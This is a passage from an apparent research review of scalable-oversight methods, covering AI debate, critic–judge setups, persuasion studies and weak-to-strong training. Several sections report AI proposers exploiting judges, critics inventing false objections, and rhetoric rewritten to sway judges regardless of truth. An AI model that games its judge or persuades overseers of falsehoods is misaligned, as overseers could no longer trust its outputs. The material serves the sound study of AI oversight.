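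Mathematics caused a different problem in pilot debates, where a critic approved the correct final answer to a competition problem without checking the key step behind it. These problems were marked by their final answer, so the approval counted as a success even though the critic had not done the oversight being measured. Elasky and colleagues therefore left such problems out of their main experiments and suggested grading the reasoning against a rubric.

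### One objection or a longer exchange

Rebuttals made no measurable difference in the May experiments. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without them on 94–99% of problems, and the whole gain came from the critic's opening statement. A developer who wants one label per answer could therefore ask for a single critique. The researchers don't extend this finding to training, where longer exchanges might help in ways that can't be seen from a one-off verdict.

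The research group Arcadia Alignment tested a setup closer to training. They sampled 50 solutions per problem and 50 critiques per solution, then studied what happens as the proposer increasingly picks whatever the judge rates highest. On programming problems with no critic, the selected solutions won the judge's approval more often but were correct less often, which means the proposer was exploiting the judge. Adding a critic removed this effect. A rebuttal round further raised the proposer's accuracy on programming problems and an older set of grid puzzles, but lowered it on formal proofs in the Lean language.

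These results are compatible with the finding that rebuttals don't change verdicts, because Arcadia Alignment measured whether the selected solution was right, not whether the judge labelled a given solution correctly. Their main analysis used only 28 questions. Selecting the critic's strongest objections brought no clear further gain over asking for one objection, which counts somewhat against the idea that competition between the two sides produces the benefit. The group started with checkable tasks because they think debate training that fails there will almost certainly fail on less clear-cut ones.

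### An essay has no failing test input

The claims below about essays and policy advice are inferences. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that their findings transfer to work that is harder to check, but they did not test this. Bowkis and colleagues also consider it unclear whether debate would work on research tasks that are hard to supervise.

Suppose an AI system recommends closing a rural hospital and moving its services to a city. A critic objects that the plan assumes ambulances will reach the city within half an hour, even in winter. The judge can read the plan to see whether it makes that assumption, and travel records may show whether the assumption is true. But the judge still has to weigh slower emergency care against better-equipped surgery, and two judges who agree on the travel times may disagree about that tradeoff. When a critic instead finds an input on which a program fails,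 the judge has no tradeoff to weigh, because that input alone proves the program wrong.

The critic–judge gap is also harder to define for the hospital plan. The researchers advise developers to measure the gap on a small labelled sample before relying on debate, but someone would first have to decide which of the plan's recommendations count as right. A critic who spotted every factual mistake could still score badly if the people who wrote the labels cared more about surgery than about ambulance times.

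Checking is easier to carry over to open-ended tasks, at least in part. A judge can look up a quotation, compare two passages that seem to conflict or ask whether a conclusion depends on an unstated cause. Elasky's team hope that debate can break one vague verdict into small claims that can be checked in these ways. However, critics in their own tests wrongly objected to a correct solution on 0.8–1.7% of the puzzles and 3.0–10.7% of the programs. They suggest that an invented rule is hard to defend against several worked examples, whereas an invented account of what a program does can convince a reader who doesn't run it. If that is right, invented objections to an essay should be even harder for a judge to detect.

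Legal rulings give some idea of how models check claims in prose. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), model judges wrote rulings after counsel introduced a planted error, which the judges could check against the correct record. They carried the error into only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but openly corrected it in just 9%, or 25% when their instructions stated the duty to check. Avoiding the error doesn't prove they consulted the record, since they might have remembered the case.

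Telling a judge to be suspicious has limits too. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether four models could tell if documents were current, given the texts and an incomplete record. When warned about the record, three of the models went back to the texts and caught most of the faults they had been missing, though the improvement was not statistically significant for one of them. Their false alarms also returned, which suggests that they had switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts without weighing the two case by case.

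### Critics on open-ended work

Several 2026 studies used critics on open-ended work, but none tested both conditions. *HeurekaBench* (2026) had a critic review an AI agent's answers to open-ended biology questions. Feedback at the end could improve the poorer answers, but feedback on the initial plan could mislead the agent. These results are about answer quality and don't show whether a weaker judge could assess the answers.

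*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tested judges on open-ended medical and scientific tasks, comparing those that wrote a critique before their verdict, after it or not at all. No arrangement was consistently best. The judges wrote their own critiques, so the tests did not include a separate, more capable critic.

In other work, another model's verdict replaces the answer key. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes critics for creative writing and research reports that are trained on scores from gpt-oss-120B. A critic can do well there by suggesting changes that this model happens to like. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), which includes disputes over scientific hypotheses, a model records whether each of the critic's demands was answered, conceded, partly met or dropped, and is instructed not to judge the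 science.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) comes closest to providing what researchers would need to measure the critic–judge gap. It rates critiques from 0 to 1, mainly by how serious a problem they pose for the position they attack, with 0.5 for a significant problem and 1 for a refutation. According to *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), the dataset contains 763 human-written critiques of 287 positions, and models are scored by how closely their ratings match those of a reference human rater. Researchers could use it to test whether a strong model's ratings match that person's more closely than a weak model's do. They would still have to show that the person's ratings are a good standard.

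## Debate before judges with prior beliefs and biases

Most of the judges described so far had no opinion on the question before the arguments began. In the 2023 reading study by Michael and colleagues, for example, judges started close to even odds because they had never seen the story. People who assess claims about masks or vaccines usually already have a view. They may dismiss good evidence against it or accept weak evidence for it, and a skilful debater may win them over by style alone. Researchers have tested for these problems in several experiments with human judges, mostly on questions that have known answers but that no calculation or test program can settle.

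### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people and selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether claims were true or false. These were drawn from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. A typical claim is that home-made cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Someone who rightly believes that masks work could still misjudge this claim.

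Each judge first gave an answer and a confidence rating. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then argued for three rounds, either as two debaters on opposite sides or as a single consultant who had a 50% chance of arguing for the right answer. Judges could question the AI systems, and they answered again at the end. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards, in points |
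|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 (not significant, p = 0.2) |

The table supports a narrower reading than Rahman and colleagues' conclusion that debate helps mainstream judges most. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Its lead over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because the consultant made them less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. That difference may be due to chance, since a direct test of whether the two groups responded differently gave p = 0.13.

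Debate did better than consultancy mainly because it kept more judges from abandoning a right answer. In 140 consultancy sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. About half of those judges switched, including 60% of the mainstream judges. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting mistakes that judges held with confidence. Of the judges who were most sure of a wrong answer, 33% switched to the right one after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that was not significant.

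Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate than after a consultancy. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy. A judge who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the consultancy score.

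In these sessions, GPT-4o had relevant sources to cite, and the judges depended on it to bring them up. The task is therefore closer to the reading experiments, where debaters could quote a text that the judge didn't have, than to the closed mathematics problems, where debate helped little. Three in ten verdicts were still wrong after a debate. Each of the 68 judges also assessed several claims, so the 896 sessions provide less information than they would if each had a different judge.

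The researchers then replaced the people with AI judges, instructing GPT-4o to answer as a person with a particular background and beliefs about COVID-19. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters knew the judge's profile, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a profile. However, they agreed with the people they imitated on 66% of debated claims, only slightly more than the roughly 61% expected from two judges with these accuracies and unrelated errors. A developer could perhaps use such judges for their accuracy, but not as stand-ins for people who hold those beliefs.

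### A second test, with one debate per judge

Carro and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2026 on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. For example, a person who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will tend to accept the claim that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, and to reject the true claim that it restricted an existing market. Each participant judged only one session, so no one could learn from earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

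Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy, leaving the debate group about nine points ahead. This result is in the same direction as that of the COVID-19 study, but the debate group started ten points behind the consultancy group and below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction on one claim carries over to others. Some judges read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about another claim within the same topic, and their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues describe this as a benefit that transfers, but the data give no statistical support for it (p = 1.0).

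Several judges together did better than one, and a weighted vote raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among judges was riskier. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, even when the judges who started out right had been more confident. In diverse panels, they switched from wrong to right more often. Among AI judges, the effect of debate depended on the model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not quite significant.

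### When the judge knows the model is usually right

Judges have little reason to defer to a consultant who is wrong half the time. But in practice people know that a capable model is right more often than not, and this knowledge can bias them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this effect by telling 192 people that a language model was correct most of the time, but not always. Each person answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, discussed them with the model, and answered again. The researchers picked the questions so that the model's answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants first read model-written arguments for both answers, a very short form of debate.

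People were 55% accurate alone and 71% accurate after the conversation, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always copying the model's answer. Those who saw both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the planned tests found no benefit from the extra arguments. However, an exploratory analysis found a benefit that matters for oversight. People who had read both sides moved less towards the model's answer and were more often right when the model was wrong.

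That caution came with worse calibration. The Brier score was 0.376 when both sides were shown, against 0.329 when they were not, whereas debate improved calibration in the COVID-19 study. The different base rates may explain the contrast, since confidence in the adviser improves calibration when the adviser is right 75% of the time and worsens it when the adviser is right 50% of the time.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 "sandwiching" experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model beat both unaided people and the model alone. On the general-knowledge questions, participants who exchanged more than one turn with the model were less likely to be right. Part of the success could come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This strategy combines the person's knowledge with the model's without scrutinising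 the model's reasoning, so it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

### Changing the rhetoric without changing the answer

A rise in judges' accuracy after a debate does not show whether the evidence persuaded them or the honest debater argued better. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* by varying rhetoric and correctness independently.

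The researchers used four detective stories with a known culprit. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, before a judge who had not read the story. Both sides set out facts, then argued, then replied to each other. After producing a plain version of each debate, the researchers rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement and left the opponent's unchanged. The rewrites altered the length, vocabulary, ordering or logic of the case. The researchers applied each type of rewrite sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the other side. This produced 64 altered debates and 4 plain ones, and each of 369 participants judged one.

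Suppose judges name the culprit in 55 of 100 plain debates. If a rewrite helps whichever side uses it, they might name the culprit 64 times when the debater accusing the culprit has the rewrite and 46 times when the opponent has it. Average accuracy is still 55%, so an experimenter who looked only at that average would conclude that rhetoric made no difference. If only the false side had the rewrite, accuracy would fall, but the experimenter could not tell from those debates alone whether the rewrite would have helped the true side as much.

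Liu and colleagues therefore modelled which side the judge chose, not whether the choice was correct. Call the side that speaks first A:

log-odds(judge chooses A) = α + βX

X is 1 when A has the rewrite, −1 when the opponent has it, and 0 in a plain debate. The constant α measures how attractive side A is regardless of the rewrite, and β measures the effect of the rewrite. Converted to percentages, that effect was 8.6 points in favour of the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). This is half the gap between the two assignments, so moving the rewrite from one side to the other would change about 17 verdicts in 100.

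The pooled result is fairly solid, but the separate estimates for the four kinds of rewrite ran from 7.1 to 11.1 points and none was statistically significant, so the experiment cannot show which techniques work. The researchers also selected the debates. They had six AI judges read every rewritten debate, and regenerated it until at least one judge moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore describe the effect of rhetoric chosen because it swayed a judge. Such rhetoric is a reasonable stand-in for what a debater trained to win might learn, but the figure is little evidence of how often ordinary AI debates contain it, because the debaters here were instructed to use it.

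The judges were also poor at solving the mysteries. They were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which is close to chance overall. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order. But each story had a fixed order, with the truthful side speaking first in two stories and second in the other two, so the same gap would also appear if the two stories where it spoke first were easier to solve.

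Only 30% of participants could identify which side had the rewrite. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so noticing the rhetoric may protect a judge. But they were asked after giving their verdict, and people may find it easier to spot manipulation in a case they have just rejected. Focusing on physical evidence may also protect judges. Those who did so in their written explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Quotations played a similar role in the reading experiments.

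### Skill on both sides and skill on one

Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. They improved both debaters together, while Liu's group changed only one, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Improving both debaters can let the side with more evidence make fuller use of it, whereas improving only one helps that side whether or not it is right.

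Which case is closer to real use depends on how developers train debaters. Two copies of one model would know the same rhetorical techniques, so some of the advantage should cancel. It would not cancel if a technique helped false answers more than true ones, for example by obscuring a gap in the evidence. The detective experiment does not measure this difference, because its main analysis pools rewrites on the true and false sides.

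Debate raised judges' accuracy by 6.9 points in the COVID-19 study, and the rewrites in the detective stories shifted verdicts by 8.6 points. The tasks differ, so the gap between the two figures isn't meaningful. Still, the benefit of hearing both sides on questions like these is not large enough for developers to ignore how each side presents its case.

### How often the wrong answer wins

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, proposed a measure of how often a debater talks an AI judge into a false answer. They used TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One model explained the correct answer neutrally, another defended a false answer forcefully, and a third copy judged, with no chance for either side to reply. The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer.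 A second version weights each verdict by the judge's confidence:

weighted rate = total confidence in wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts

If a judge is wrong on 3 questions out of 10, its unweighted error rate is 0.30. Suppose its confidence is 0.9 on each wrong verdict and 0.6 on each right one. Its confidence-weighted error rate is then 2.7 / (2.7 + 4.2), or 0.39, which is higher because the judge is more confident in its wrong verdicts than in its right ones.

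Across five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the weighted rate was generally lowest when answers were 90 to 120 words long. Most models did worse on questions that the dataset's makers had not designed as traps. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that judges may be less suspicious of ordinary-looking questions.

With two options, the plain override rate is the judge's error rate. It therefore includes questions the judge would have got wrong without hearing any argument, where nothing was overridden. The true answer was also always argued in a neutral tone and the false one in a forceful tone, so the design can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of truth, whereas the detective experiment can. A better override rate would count only judges who began with the right answer. That rate can be calculated for people in the COVID-19 study, where a consultant arguing for the wrong answer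 overrode 51% of correct first answers.

### Does the truth have an advantage?

Irving and colleagues based debate on the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A weaker version is that a single adviser persuades more easily when telling the truth. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found only limited evidence for this weaker version in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer.

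When people started out confident, the model was more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. In the first conversations of two experiments, which covered questions people felt sure about, it persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. This difference disappeared on the questions people were least sure about. In the first experiment, the model persuaded 76% of them when it argued for true answers and 82% when it argued for false ones, and the difference was not significant. The researchers think that people who know little about a question are poorly equipped to detect a mistake.

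This is a problem for oversight by a lone adviser, because a supervisor most needs help on those questions. An opposing adviser might supply the missing knowledge. In the COVID-19 study, judges who began with low confidence were right 77% of the time after a debate and 56% after a consultancy. These percentages are consistent with only about 30 debates and 55 consultancies, so the estimate is rough.

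Experience with the assistant helped students only when they could check its answers. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had been wrong on the first four questions persuaded 61% of them on the fifth, and one that had always been right persuaded 95%. Without that feedback, the figures were 89% and 90%. Supervisors of open-ended work rarely have correct answers to check against.

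AI systems are becoming more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts had researched the issue and could win £1,000. The AI's advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. More information can give people a good reason to change their minds, but it can also hide a weak point, and counting how many people changed their minds doesn't show which happened.

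### Questions without an answer key

Every experiment so far in this section that scored accuracy used questions with a right answer. Some of the topics were fiercely contested, such as COVID-19, but Rahman's group kept only claims that reliable sources could verify. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, did not require verifiable answers. They collected moral dilemmas, such as a conflict between obeying the law and keeping a promise, and contentious questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

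The researchers asked four models for their stance on each question five times, then again with the question reworded. They kept the 145 questions on which every model's stance stayed the same after the rewording. The models then debated in pairs, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. Since no verdict could count as correct, the researchers reported how often each debater won. They also calculated Elo ratings from the wins and had another model compare the quality of the arguments.

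Debaters won more often when they defended the stance they had given beforehand, yet the model that compared arguments rated those against a debater's own stance as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. Carro and colleagues take the first result as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. It could also be that the judge leaned towards the same moral views as the debaters, as models trained in similar ways often might, and so preferred those positions whoever defended them. On a factual question, an experimenter could check the winning answers against a key, but these moral questions have no key, so a win shows only that the judge accepted the position.

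When the researchers described a judge whose outlook clashed with a model's earlier stance, the same debaters also tended to choose the side that would suit the judge. A debater that does this on a factual question risks defending an answer marked false in the answer key, but nothing in the score penalises it for doing so on a moral question.

Experimenters can still detect some of a judge's faults without an answer key by looking at how its verdicts change. If a judge hears the same two speeches in the opposite order and reverses the verdict, the order decided at least one of the two outcomes. In the 2025 debates where the models spoke in turn, the judge favoured whoever spoke second. But passing such consistency tests doesn't show that a judge is fair, because a judge who always sides with the landlord, whatever the tenant argues, would pass all of them.

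Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used a related test on law. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had split, as a sign that competent experts disagree. Four AI models of differing skill wrote arguments for both parties in every case, and 20 AI judge set-ups decided between them. Their measure for a pair of advocates is:

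persuadability = |wins of advocate 1 − wins of advocate 2| / (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, this gives 50/200 = 0.25. Each advocate argues for a randomly chosen party, so the merits of the cases should cancel out, and any remaining gap in wins reflects who was arguing. The detective experiment uses the same reasoning, but here no culprit is known.

Every judge was persuadable to some degree. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of trials, depending on the judge. It is hard to say which judge is best. Judges in a legal system should respond to good arguments, so being impossible to persuade would be a failing. A judge may be hard to persuade because it reasons independently, or because it cannot tell strong arguments from weak ones and decides more or less at random. Suttle and Lillis ran further trials to distinguish these explanations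 and found that the second may be true of some models. High persuadability is ambiguous too, since the stronger advocate may have raised a relevant point that the weaker one missed.

Asking judges how satisfied they are avoids the need for an answer key, but judges can be satisfied with wrong answers. The students in the GPT-4.5 experiments rated their assistant's reliability from 1 to 7. Among those who received no feedback, the average rating was 3.9 if the assistant had argued for the wrong answer in all four opening conversations and 4.5 if it had been right each time, a difference that was not significant. Jones and colleagues could tell that the first group was being misled because the questions had known answers. If the topic had been the hospital closure or the broken promise, the ratings would have looked much the same, and nobody could have told which group was being misled.

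## Weak-to-strong training on language tasks, chess and human preferences

Debate is meant to improve a weak judge's verdicts, whereas weak-to-strong training uses those verdicts unchanged as training labels and relies on the stronger model to do better than its labels. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in December 2023 and ran the same procedure on language tasks, chess puzzles and human preferences between chatbot replies. The results differed greatly between the three, an early sign that success in one domain may not carry over to another.

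### One procedure, three kinds of label

The researchers started from base models in the GPT-4 family, which had been trained only to predict text. The largest had taken roughly ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. In each setting, they fine-tuned a small model, training it further on correctly labelled examples of that one task. This model, the weak supervisor, then labelled a fresh set of examples. They fine-tuned a larger model on those labels to get the student, and separately on the true labels to get the ceiling.

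The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as common sense, science, sentiment and ethics. The researchers turned every item into a yes-or-no question and balanced the two answers, so guessing would score 50%. The supervisor's label was a probability, for example 0.8 that a proposed answer is right.

For chess, the model read the moves of a game so far and wrote the next one, and the answer key gave the best move. The supervisor learned from 50,000 puzzles and the student from another 50,000. Here each label was only the move to which the supervisor assigned the highest probability, without the probability itself.

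The third setting was reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of two replies a person will prefer, and developers train a chatbot to produce replies that score well. Burns's group used comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT. Each model scored both replies and converted the difference into a probability that a person would prefer one to the other. The supervisor's probabilities became the student's labels.

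| Setting | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Remedy that helped, and by how much |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | More than 20% even at very wide gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss: median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the gap was small | Training through intermediate models: higher PGR, especially for large students |
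| ChatGPT preferences | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on unrated conversations: 10 to 20 points more |

GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on the language tasks when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The preference result is even weaker than its PGR suggests, because accuracy on preferences in the published plots ranges only from about 60% to 72%. Recovering a tenth of that gap adds about one percentage point at most.

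The chess results don't fit a simple split in which the method works on tasks with right answers and fails on matters of opinion. Chess puzzles have the clearest answer key of the three settings, yet PGR fell as the student grew, and some large students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. Their PGR is negative when measured from that model without fine-tuning, the floor that Hase and colleagues prefer.

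Four of the 22 language datasets test moral judgements about justice, duty, virtue and utilitarian comparisons, with labels that the datasets' makers treat as correct. Comparing results on these four with results on the rest would give direct evidence on whether value-laden tasks are harder for the method. But readers cannot make this comparison, because the researchers replaced the datasets' names with numbers in their plots for confidentiality.

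### The confidence loss

To discourage the student from copying its supervisor's mistakes, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective, the auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for agreeing with itself:

L(f) = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here f(x) is the probability that the student assigns to "right" on example x, and f_w(x) is the weak supervisor's probability. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. f̂_t(x) is the student's own prediction, rounded to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

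The two terms together amount to training on a blended target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose the supervisor gives the wrong pencil answer, 340, a probability of 0.8 of being right, and the student gives it 0.3, which a threshold of 0.5 rounds down to 0. At the start of training, α is zero and the target is 0.8, so training pulls the student towards the mistake. Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, which is below the student's 0.3, so training makes the student more confident that 340 is wrong. With α at 0.5, the target would be 0.4, and the student's probability would still rise slightly.

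The same mechanism would also reinforce the student's own mistakes. On the language tasks this seems to have been the smaller problem, at least when the student was much larger than the supervisor. The loss helped on most datasets, and on many of them the student nearly reached the ceiling even with the smallest supervisors. When student and supervisor were close in size, the loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

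It also uses outside information. Because the researchers had balanced the datasets, they could reset the threshold for every batch so that exactly half the examples count as right. This made little difference on most datasets but a significant difference on a few. They consider the balancing practical only when there are few possible answers, which rules out tasks like writing a chess move or an essay.

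### Remedies that worked in one place

For chess, the team tried bootstrapping, which put two intermediate models between the tiny model and the huge one. Each model supervised the next larger one, with new puzzles at each step. This helped because supervision in chess had already worked well when the gap in model size was small. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none on preferences, where PGR had not fallen as the gap widened and smaller steps were therefore less useful.

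For preferences, the researchers added a step they call generative fine-tuning. Before training the student on weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including both good and bad replies, with the human ratings removed. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 points. When they also stopped training at the best point, PGR became competitive with the other two settings, but they used the true labels to find that point.

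Burns's group also tried stronger penalties on the model's weights, smaller updates during fine-tuning, rephrased inputs, and a loss function designed for noisy labels, but found no real improvement over plain fine-tuning. Keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but no longer helped when they were 70 to 80% accurate. The group did not tune each of these methods carefully, so a better version of one might work.

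No remedy worked everywhere, and someone with only unlabelled preference data would have had no particular reason to choose generative fine-tuning over bootstrapping.

### Why were preferences so hard?

Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language tasks and the reward models as an open question. They tested only one of three plausible explanations.

The explanation they tested is that the task is less *salient* to the base model. A model trained on a great deal of text probably already represents whether a sentence is positive or a science answer is true. It may not represent as readily which of two chatbot replies a rater would choose. If so, weak labels have little existing knowledge to elicit. Generative fine-tuning makes chatbot conversations more familiar to the model without revealing any ratings, and it improved the results, as this explanation predicts. But it might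 have helped for more ordinary reasons, such as getting the model used to the format. Even after the gain, much of the gap remained.

Prompting experiments on seven of the language tasks were consistent with these results. For the largest models, five correctly labelled examples in the prompt did about as well as fine-tuning on weak labels, so much of the ability that fine-tuning recovered on those tasks was evidently easy to elicit already.

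Noisy labels are the second candidate. People disagree about chatbot replies, and some choose carelessly. But noise in the answer key used for testing cannot lower PGR by itself if it is random. If a share e of the test labels is flipped at random, then

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

and the factor (1 − 2e) cancels out of the ratio. Take a supervisor, student and ceiling that are really 60%, 75% and 90% accurate. With a quarter of the test labels flipped, they appear to be 55%, 62.5% and 70% accurate, and PGR is 0.5 in both cases. What noise does is squeeze the three scores together, so that ordinary sampling error matters more.

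Random noise in training labels also does less damage than one might expect. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model on human comparisons that scored 84.3% on RewardBench, a standard test of such models. The score was still 80.4% when a quarter of the training labels were arbitrary and 75.7% when half were. The experiment had no weak supervisor, so it bears on the question only indirectly. Real disagreement is also not random. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), it concentrates on complex or ambiguous prompts, and then the cancellation described above no longer holds. Noise may still be part of the explanation, but only if it is patterned in this way.

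The third candidate, the ceiling, makes the preference figure uncertain but doesn't explain why it is poor. The ceiling may be low on preferences because raters are hard to predict, but a ceiling that is too low would make PGR look too high by shrinking the denominator. Generative fine-tuning raised the ceiling too, so the original ceiling had understated what the model could do. Against the higher ceiling, the original students recovered even less than 10%.

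A student that disagrees with its supervisor about which of two replies is better may also be applying a defensible standard of its own, such as favoring short answers, but the score counts this as an error. Burns and colleagues did not measure how much of the missing 90% comes from such cases.

### What a student needs to have already

Later theoretical work gives some reason to expect results to differ between domains. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) analysed simple models in which they could calculate exactly when a student beats its teacher, and found three ways this can happen.

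The first two mechanisms concern regularization, a penalty during training that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely. In the first, the teacher's penalty is too small, so the teacher learns the noise in its own training labels, and a student with a well-chosen penalty can smooth some of that noise away. If the teacher's penalty was already at or above its best value, a student using the same kind of penalty cannot beat the teacher. This mechanism does not depend on whether the task is arithmetic or a matter of taste. In the second, a student can beat even a well-tuned teacher if the student's penalty is better suited to the structure of the task.

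The third does depend on the task. Moniri and Hassani suppose that a task has an easy part specific to it and a hard part shared with many other tasks. The teacher learns only the easy part. A student that has already learned the hard part in pretraining can learn the easy part from the teacher's labels and combine the two. In the pencil problem, the student might learn little more from the weak labels than to mark whether the answer is right, and do the multiplication using what it already knows. Moniri and Hassani also describe work by Xue and colleagues, who propose that the gain depends on the overlap between what the teacher has failed to learn and what the student learned in pretraining.

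For the results above, this suggests that checkability matters less than whether the student learned the hard part of the task in pretraining. Arithmetic and common sense appear throughout ordinary text in a fairly consistent form, but the preferences of one company's raters probably do not. This inference comes from models much simpler than GPT-4, and it is compatible with the salience explanation but does not confirm it.

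A second group of theories ties the student's gain to its disagreement with the teacher. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove a bound of this form:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + ε

The misfit is the average distance between the student's predictions and the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.10 and ε is 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.22. The bound guarantees that the student beats the teacher only when ε is smaller than the misfit. ε is zero when the student's predictions match an average over the different teachers that could have produced that student. Averaging cancels errors specific to individual teachers but leaves the errors they all make. Xu and colleagues also find that a student gains more when its predictions are more confident, which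 may be part of the reason the confidence loss works.

*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang et al., 2025) shows that the student's error can differ from the teacher's, in either direction, by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. A student must therefore disagree with its teacher to outperform it, but disagreement can also make it worse. In the paper's experiments, which used comparisons between more and less harmless replies, better teachers produced better students, as the bound would suggest. When a strong model disagrees with a weak teacher on mathematics, it is usually because the strong model has calculated correctly. There is less reason to assume that its disagreements about preferences bring it closer to the raters' judgments.

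### Reward models on a second dataset

Burns's group tested each student on the same kind of data it was trained on. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the raters and prompts change. They used three public datasets of comparisons about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained on one and tested on the others in the same category. The supervisors had 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the students had 8 billion.

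On the dataset they had trained on, students often came close to the ceiling, which looks much better than the 10% of 2023. But the ceiling was sometimes barely above the supervisor. One student trained with the confidence loss had a PGR of 1,537.5%, so its gain over the supervisor was about fifteen times the gap between supervisor and ceiling. If it gained one percentage point, for example, the ceiling was only 0.07 points above the supervisor. PGR is close to meaningless in such a case, and Le and colleagues also report plain differences in accuracy.

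Those differences are small and do not transfer well to other datasets. A student trained on one harmlessness dataset beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on that dataset but by only 0.52 points on another. The student with the very high PGR had a slightly negative transfer score, −0.39, on a second harmlessness dataset. All three datasets are supposed to measure harmlessness, but a student can evidently learn the preferences of one group of raters, or patterns in one collection of prompts, without learning much about harmlessness.

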